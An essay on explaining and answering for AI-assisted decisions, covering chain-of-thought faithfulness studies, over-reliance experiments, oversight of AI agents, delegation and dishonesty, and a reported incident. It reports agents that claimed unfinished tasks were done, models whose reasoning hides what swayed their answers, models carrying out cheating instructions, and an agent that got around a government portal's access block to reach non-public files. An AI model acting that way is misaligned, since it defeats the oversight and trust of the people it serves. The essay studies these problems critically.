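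A common test of this is to ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and co-authors ran this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

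Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rates vary too much to support a general claim about whether language models acknowledge what influenced them. A user would need results for the model she uses, ideally for the kind of influence she is worried about.

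One type of hint was a suggestion from the user, which the models acknowledged, on average, in 53.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Suppose Herbert types "I'm not sure about April" before asking for an assessment. The model may mark April down because of his remark but explain the low mark by her lack of management experience. Herbert will then think he has an independent second opinion, although it partly reflects his own doubt.

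A user who reads only a model's answer will usually see no mention of the hint. When Young searched for keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts that the models produced before answering acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. He takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since Young also found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

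Some researchers think the test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. People also leave things out of honest explanations. The paper adds that the test can err in the other direction, because a model may mention the hint only when comparing it with an answer it has already reached. In one of the paper's tests, the hint is that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the hint led the model to reconsider the evidence, and the rationale accurately describes that evidence, the rationale is incomplete but not false. Herbert could still evaluate the evidence, but he couldn't tell that the model would have given a different answer without the hint.

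A model's rationales also depend on who configured it. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) gave three modest-sized models some additional training on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating. One version of each model learned ordinary rules, and another learned rules rewritten to violate the ordinary ones. The researchers then asked the models to choose and justify an action in dilemmas, such as one in which an assistant discovers that someone is keeping a secret from his partner.

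Two researchers classified a sample of the justifications without knowing which version had produced them. In the original LLaMA model, 40% cited rules or professional boundaries, and another 40% cited moral principles such as honesty. In the version trained to break the rules, 85% appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. A single instruction at the start could change these patterns. Every sampled justification from every version of LLaMA cited moral principles when the instruction emphasised honesty and fairness, and 85% of the original model's justifications appealed to self-interest when it encouraged the opposite.

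These percentages are based on about 20 justifications per condition, so 85% means 17. The effect was weaker in a second model, Qwen, and a third, Pixtral, produced a lot of nonsense. But the pattern is clear enough to matter for users, who often can't see the instructions given to the model. If Herbert's company, or the firm that sold it the software, tells a model to emphasise fairness, he may read fair-sounding reasons for whatever it recommends.

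Nguyen and colleagues don't test whether the justifications were faithful. They think faithfulness matters less for accountability, because a forum judges the explanation it receives and not what goes on inside the actor. That seems doubtful, because a tribunal also wants to know whether the explanation is true, which is why it cross-examines people and looks at their emails. Their proposal that auditors compare rationales with the training data and instructions seems more convincing, since this could expose who gave a system its tendency to defend concealment. They also observe that clear and consistent justifications for harmful acts are harder to contest than muddled ones.

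An explanation that looks good can even make users less likely to evaluate an output. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes behind the legal requirement that decision-makers give reasons: to improve the decision, to let people challenge it, to respect both parties as autonomous people, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. It argues that machine-made explanations for the public serve only the last purpose well. For example, an official who has to write down her reasons may slow down and change her mind for fear of looking foolish, but a system has no such fear. The argument is about systems that replace a human decision-maker. Herbert still makes the decision, so having to give reasons could still make him more careful, provided he has to write them himself and can't forward the system's.

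### Experiments on whether users evaluate advice

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and co-authors tested explanations on 457 hospital clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants). Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients, they also saw an AI system's predictions. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw explanations with these predictions, in chest X-rays that highlighted the areas that had influenced the prediction.

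The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions. For example, one biased system rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The highlighted areas could then be irrelevant to the diagnosis, like the snow that LIME highlighted.

| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
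| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased systems by a little over two points, which could easily have been chance. Most of the harm remained even though the clinicians could, at least in principle, see what was influencing the system. The highlighted X-rays may have been too hard to interpret, and a plain sentence such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, but the study doesn't provide enough evidence to tell. It does show that explanations good enough to expose a fault to somebody looking for one may not protect somebody who is busy diagnosing a patient.

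More recent work suggests that people often accept an answer even if they could check it without any explanation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. (The ball costs 5 cents.)

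Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton was simply ChatGPT in a window. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Participants with access consulted it on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after its mistakes.

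Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one defined task but keeps control of the reasoning. The basic pattern held under time pressure. It also held when people were paid for correct answers and told after each question whether they had been right, though this combination may have weakened it. People were more likely to surrender if they trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less, or scored lower on a reasoning test.

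Surrendering can make sense if only accuracy matters. If a correct chatbot always raised people's scores by 25 points and a wrong one always lowered them by 15, people would do better using it as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Most chatbots are right much more often than that on such puzzles. But a participant who had copied a wrong answer would have had trouble explaining why she believed it. She would probably have been surprised to be asked, since she felt surer than the people who had worked out their own answers.

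*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews several studies which found that people can also rely on a system too little. In one of them, Schemmer and co-authors (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answer. They were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases, although they earned extra money for being right.

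What people know about a system's record also has little effect on how often they agree with it. In a 2019 study by Yin and co-authors, participants told that a system was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Seeing the system's actual performance had a larger effect, but participants who had seen it get everything right still disagreed with it on at least a tenth of the later questions.

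Dell'Acqua's 2022 study, the closest to Herbert's situation, had 181 professional recruiters each evaluate 44 applicants. Recruiters with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate. The better system made them spend less time on the applications and click on fewer things. Experience helped recruiters with the worse system but hurt those with the better one, apparently because experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves.

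This evidence doesn't show that explanations are useless. Shaw and Nave mainly varied whether the chatbot was right, and Dell'Acqua varied how accurate the system was, so neither study tested what a good explanation would have done. But both suggest that a user has to want to evaluate the output before an explanation can help her do it. Herbert noticed that he disagreed with the system because he had already read the applications and formed an opinion. A recruiter who looks at the ranking first may never disagree with it.

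### Explanation and better outcomes

Several philosophers hold that accuracy matters and explanation is optional. London, for example, argued in 2019 that medicine has often used treatments without understanding why they work, and that insisting on explainable systems will harm patients if those systems are less accurate. Buijsman compares this view to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, which holds that a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial, which we accept if it generally convicts only the guilty, even though nobody can guarantee that it always will.

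Buijsman accepts this standard for the sake of argument and says that it supports explainability. In high-risk settings, a person usually stands between the system and the outcome, often because the law requires it. The standard should therefore be applied to the final decisions, which can be much less accurate than the system, as the hotel reviews show. He also argues that explanations help people improve a system over time. If somebody complains about a decision, the organisation has to know what went wrong before it can fix it. He adds that explainability may reduce accuracy less than critics suppose, since studies haven't found a clear trade-off between the two.

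His opponents could instead conclude from the hotel reviews that removing people would give the best outcomes, if the system is right 86% of the time and people who use it are right 54% of the time. That is quite tempting for fake reviews but harder to accept for parole or cancer treatment, where the people affected can demand that somebody answer for the decision, and where a hidden fault could harm many of them before anyone noticed.

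Evidence that people use opaque systems badly also doesn't show that explanations would fix this. In the *JAMA* study, explanations made little difference where they mattered most. Buijsman admits that current explanations typically fall short of what his argument requires, so he concludes that we should be able to explain the final decision, not that every system must be explainable. He also thinks we should avoid arrangements in which the system largely makes the decision and a person only checks the output. An opaque system can still help in other roles, as long as the people using it can explain their decision without referring to the system.

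Herbert might do this by using the system to search rather than to rank. It could flag a certificate in April's application that he had overlooked, or the fact that nobody has contacted her last employer. He doesn't need to know how it found these things, because he can read the certificate and call the employer. If he then leaves her off the shortlist because the employer told him she had invented half her experience, he can give her that reason, and she can dispute it.

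## Actions that AI agents take for a person

Herbert decides about one applicant at a time, so if he leaves April off the shortlist, she can ask him why. It is harder to know what to ask someone whose AI agent takes many steps that she never decides on. Suppose an agent handles 240 of a professor's messages in an eight-hour day. Checking each one for a minute would take her four hours, which could defeat the purpose of using the agent. So she doesn't deliberate about most of what the agent does in her name, and she has no reasons of her own to give for it.

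*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the principal, the person for whom an AI agent acts, do most of her thinking before and after the agent acts. The paper's example is the Secretary Agent, which works for the head of a research group. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, books meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention.

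### An agenda set in advance

Before the agent starts, the principal writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which might look like this for the head of a research group:

- Purposes: keep two days a week free for research.
- Limits on the agent's authority: never send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
- Considerations for cases that the rules don't settle: students depend on her more than journalists do.
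- Conditions for handing a decision back to her: somebody mentions an illness or a complaint.

Afterwards, she inspects what the agent did, including its logs and the justifications it produced, and revises the agenda. The agenda should include both her own preferences and the normative reasons that come with her roles. For example, her university's confidentiality rules and her duties as a supervisor to her students apply to her whether or not she cares about them.

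The proposal develops an older idea called meaningful human control. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, traces this idea to the debate about autonomous weapons. Many people in that debate concluded that supervising a very fast system doesn't by itself give a person effective control of it. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. And at least one person must understand what the system can do and appreciate that she is morally responsible for it.

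An agent can respond well to some of a person's reasons while ignoring others. A self-driving car might brake, merge and give way at the right moments, but still fail to follow its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues call the reasons for braking now "proximal", because they are close to a single act, and the plans and values behind the trip "distal". They think the agenda should mainly supply the distal ones. A human secretary learns these over years in the office, and her employer can ask her whether she sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues think no such method works reliably for an AI agent, so the principal has to write the plans and values down. This may be a little pessimistic, since a language model's training text contains a great deal about what supervisors owe their students, though not what a particular supervisor promised her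 own students last week.

*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues similarly, using military examples, that a system can extend its user's will, and so remain under her control, even if nobody supervises it while it operates. It contrasts such systems with ones onto which people offload their will. A principal whose only instruction to the Secretary Agent is "deal with my mail" seems closer to offloading.

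### The students who couldn't get a meeting

Baum and colleagues describe a week in which the agent has a sensible reason for every meeting it declines: the slot is taken, it doesn't recognise the name, or the topic is peripheral. But most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice and their requests compete with longer-standing commitments to journalists and collaborators.

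Suppose that 18 of the week's 60 requests come from students, and that the agent declines 14 of those 18 but only 6 of the other 42. The principal would object as soon as she saw these totals, but she could read any one of the 20 refusals without noticing anything wrong.

If a student asks why he couldn't get a meeting, his supervisor can tell him what she instructed the agent to do and why. She might justify the pattern by arguing that the other commitments were more urgent that week. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda should have treated supervision separately but arguing that she couldn't reasonably have known this. Baum and colleagues say that if she can do neither, she may be open to blame. The excuse seems rather weak here, because anyone who has supervised students for a few years knows that they ask for meetings at the last minute.

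Her account leaves out why she declined his request in particular, because she never considered it. The log may show that the slot was taken, which may be a good reason, but it wasn't hers, and presenting it as hers would be rationalizing. She can truthfully say, "The agent declined your request because I was already busy, and I didn't see it." This may surprise him if the refusal began "I'm so sorry" and was signed with her name.

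She also can't give a reason for the pattern, because nobody saw any reason to turn students away. She can only explain what caused it, which is that students ask late and her agenda didn't allow for this. This explanation helps her see what to change. She still has to explain why she left the students out of the agenda and say how often she checked what the agent was doing.

### Answering without being at fault

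Suppose she wrote a careful agenda, prohibited the agent from sharing confidential drafts, and read its logs every week. The agent then exposes a collaborator's draft in a way that nothing in its earlier behaviour had suggested. Baum and colleagues hold that she still owes the collaborator an answer. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea from *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) by Kiener, one of the four co-authors. Kiener (2025) has since made it the central idea of a book.

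Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that a person is answerable for a harm, even if she wasn't at fault, when she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Every driver has an obligation to guard against accidents, and he caused one, so the child's parents can demand an answer from him. If everyone knows that he wasn't at fault, he can simply answer that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Strict liability in law doesn't require fault either, but showing due care would not help a defendant there, whereas it lets the driver avoid blame.

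Kiener bases his argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, and Kiener thinks the next best thing includes answering to the parents. If the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again.

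Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Someone might accept that the driver owes the parents sympathy but deny that he owes them an explanation. Kiener says that answering sometimes requires only an acknowledgement or an apology, which makes his view easier to accept but also less demanding.

Shoemaker, who ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgement, thinks the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement that he endorses or has grounds to revise. The driver also had no opportunity to respond to the danger, since he couldn't have foreseen it. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the driver had an earlier opportunity. He could get his brakes checked and slow down near schools, and such precautions are a way of responding to the reasons against running people over. The principal has a similar opportunity whenever she writes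 or revises her agenda.

This also changes whether we should hold Herbert answerable when he rejects April on the advice of a biased system. Kozlovski argues that he isn't answerable for the discrimination, because he can't say why the system recommended rejecting her and is only a messenger. On Kiener's view, Herbert is answerable, because his rejection of April was discriminatory and a personnel manager has an obligation to guard against discrimination. Kiener's view seems right, since April has every reason to ask Herbert what he did to make sure the system was fair, which a messenger couldn't tell her.

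Kiener agrees with Babushkina that an answer can't be purely causal, but his condition doesn't require the person to have evaluated anything. A principal who copied her agenda from a website is just as answerable as one who spent a week on it, though, like the careless adopter, she will have no good answer.

Even the careful principal can't fully meet Babushkina's standard. She has grounds for thinking that her agenda was sound and that the agent would follow it, like the doctor who tested a dosage tool in January and relied on it in June, but not for thinking that it was right to turn away a particular student. Explaining her policy is probably enough when the student wanted a half-hour meeting, but it would not be if the agent had refused to postpone his exam after his father's death. She should therefore instruct the agent to hand back to her any decision for which the person affected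 could reasonably demand reasons specific to his case.

Other people may be answerable too. If the agent ignored a good agenda, Baum and colleagues would also require an answer from the company that supplied the agent. On Kiener's view, this doesn't make the principal less answerable, because he rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. He thinks that a larger causal contribution can strengthen a person's obligation to answer, and may be a reason to ask her first. Baum and colleagues call the order in which people should answer a tractable problem, but a student may still struggle to get an answer if his supervisor refers him to the company and the company doesn't reply to his emails.

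### Luck and the appearance of control

Two principals might write the same agenda and forget to mention students. One principal's students happen to ask for meetings weeks in advance, so the agent books them all. The other's students ask late and get no meetings. If we call only the second agenda inadequate, we seem to be blaming its writer for bad luck.

Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal shifts moral luck without removing it, since it is a matter of luck whether a principal's agenda covers the cases that come up. They argue that she is answerable for what the agent does either way, and that luck affects only whether she can justify or excuse it, or is open to blame. They add that accepting some luck is part of having any role.

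This reply is weaker in practice than in theory, because even if both principals are answerable, nobody is likely to question the lucky one, just as nobody questions the adopter whose animal turns out to be a dog. Inspection helps a little, because she may notice the gap in her agenda before it hurts anyone. She could also test the agenda on invented requests before using the agent, as Baum and colleagues suggest.

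A different worry is that agendas, logs and inspection records could make it look as if somebody is in control when nobody is. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They reply that it is easier to identify if the agenda states reasons, the principal looks for patterns across many actions, and she remains answerable regardless of her paperwork. They admit that these measures don't prevent it.

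The student can't tell just from an agenda's existence whether his supervisor ever looks at it. A better sign would be that she has changed it after an inspection and can say what she found. Even a conscientious principal may have trouble overseeing an agent, because she relies partly on its reports. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shapira and co-authors in which agents reported finishing tasks that the computer's records showed were unfinished. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents can't yet meet the conditions for this kind of oversight, people should wait before using them.

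### When reasons don't settle the choice

A principal's agenda can also be good without determining what the agent should do. Baum and colleagues mention a student who urgently needs time on the day a funder expects a report. It may be reasonable either to see the student or to finish the report, with neither being the right answer.

Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is common. He takes an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and usually it doesn't.

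Kozlovski thinks that if designers gave each consideration a number and had the agent add them up, they would often be inventing a precision that doesn't exist. He imagines an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. The officer has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation, and Kozlovski finds it absurd to suppose that the officer could calculate the best response.

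It can be hard to answer for what a system chose when there were good reasons for each option. If a system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another because of the patient's age, the doctor can't explain the choice just by citing age, because other considerations favoured the other patient. Kozlovski compares this to a meal planner that chooses a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess", which doesn't explain why creaminess mattered more than the pear's sweetness. He says the doctor would need to know which trade-offs the designers had built into the system. Some theorists think systems should make no recommendation in such cases, but he points out that this could make them much less useful.

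The doctor's position may be a little better than this suggests. She could truthfully say that both choices were reasonable and explain how the hospital settles such cases. The patient who missed out might dispute the method, but he couldn't complain that she had ignored a decisive reason in his favour. But she can't honestly present the result as the only reasonable one.

Ruth Chang, whose work Kozlovski discusses, thinks people shape who they are by committing to one option when reasons don't settle the matter. A supervisor who sees the student and sends the report late has perhaps decided what sort of supervisor to be. If the agent books the afternoon for the report, nobody has made that decision. One afternoon hardly matters, but if the agent resolves every such conflict in the funder's favour, the students have a serious complaint, even though each decision was reasonable. The principal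 should therefore decide these conflicts herself when she can, and otherwise at least check which way they usually go.

### What people request when they delegate

All of this assumes that the principal wants the agent to act well. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what happens when cheating pays. In the first two main studies, with 597 and 801 participants, people rolled a die ten times in private and received one US cent for each point they reported. Some reported the results themselves, and others delegated this to a machine in one of three ways.

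| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The percentages were similar in both studies, although participants in the second could choose whether to delegate and only about half did. Köbis and colleagues suggest that examples and dials make cheating easier because people don't have to tell the machine exactly how to cheat. To cheat, a participant writing rules has to write something like "if I roll a 2, report a 6", while one using the dial only has to turn it towards profit.

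If asked, she might say that she only wanted to earn more and that the machine did the lying, but this would be a poor excuse, because the only way to earn more from a given roll was to report a higher number. Real tasks are rarely so simple. A landlord who tells an agent to maximise his rental income may not know whether it will advertise better or lie about the damp. He should find out, or tell it not to lie, because instructions that give a goal but no limits are very much like the dial.

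In another study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. Participants said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of these instructions, and they did not clearly ask for more from machines than from people. In a version about tax, where the tax went to the Red Cross, participants intended 82.9% of their income to be declared when the agent was a machine and 85.0% when it was a person.

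The agents differed much more. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A human assistant who refuses to lie may also ask her employer why he wants her to, and he then has to think of an answer or drop the idea. If an agent simply complies, he loses that occasion to evaluate his reasons.

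Warnings made the models cheat less. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness would be easier to use across many tasks, but it reduced cheating less. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced them, so current agents may comply more or less often. The results for the dial are less likely to become outdated, since they concern what people ask for.

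### The Medicare statistics portal

An incident in Australia raised many of these questions about a company, OpenAI. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents was researching public spending on medicine and visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked the agent from certain information, and that the agent got around the restriction and reached non-public files. OpenAI said these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that its models had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

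OpenAI identified the incident in a review it began after its agents attacked the Hugging Face platform in July. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the company didn't notify the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident. Albanese announced the incident publicly two weeks later.

This is a sequence of events, and a forensic investigation should be able to add to it. The company said its models had been trying to look up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". From this, the government can learn what the agent was supposed to be doing and that the company denies wanting the intrusion. But the lorry driver didn't intend to hit the child either, and denying intent isn't enough to answer for what happened. The company would also have to say what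 limits it had placed on the agent, why it thought they were adequate, and whether anybody was checking what the agent did when a website refused a request.

Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", but the agent can't answer to Australia for what it did. Baum and colleagues limit their account to principals who are individual people. A company is more complicated because one employee may have set the research task, another designed the restrictions and a third read the logs. On Kiener's view, each of them is answerable if they contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against it, so the company may need to combine several people's reasons into one explanation.

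The delay needs a separate explanation. For any period when OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion, it has to explain why its monitoring missed it. Once the company knew, people there decided when to tell the government, and they can't explain that decision by saying that a model behaved unexpectedly. They may have had a good reason, such as wanting to confirm what had happened before alarming anyone, or a bad one, such as hoping to avoid embarrassment. The dates are consistent with either reason, so the government has to ask them.

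Officials owe an explanation too. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts revealed "delays and worries in Canberra".
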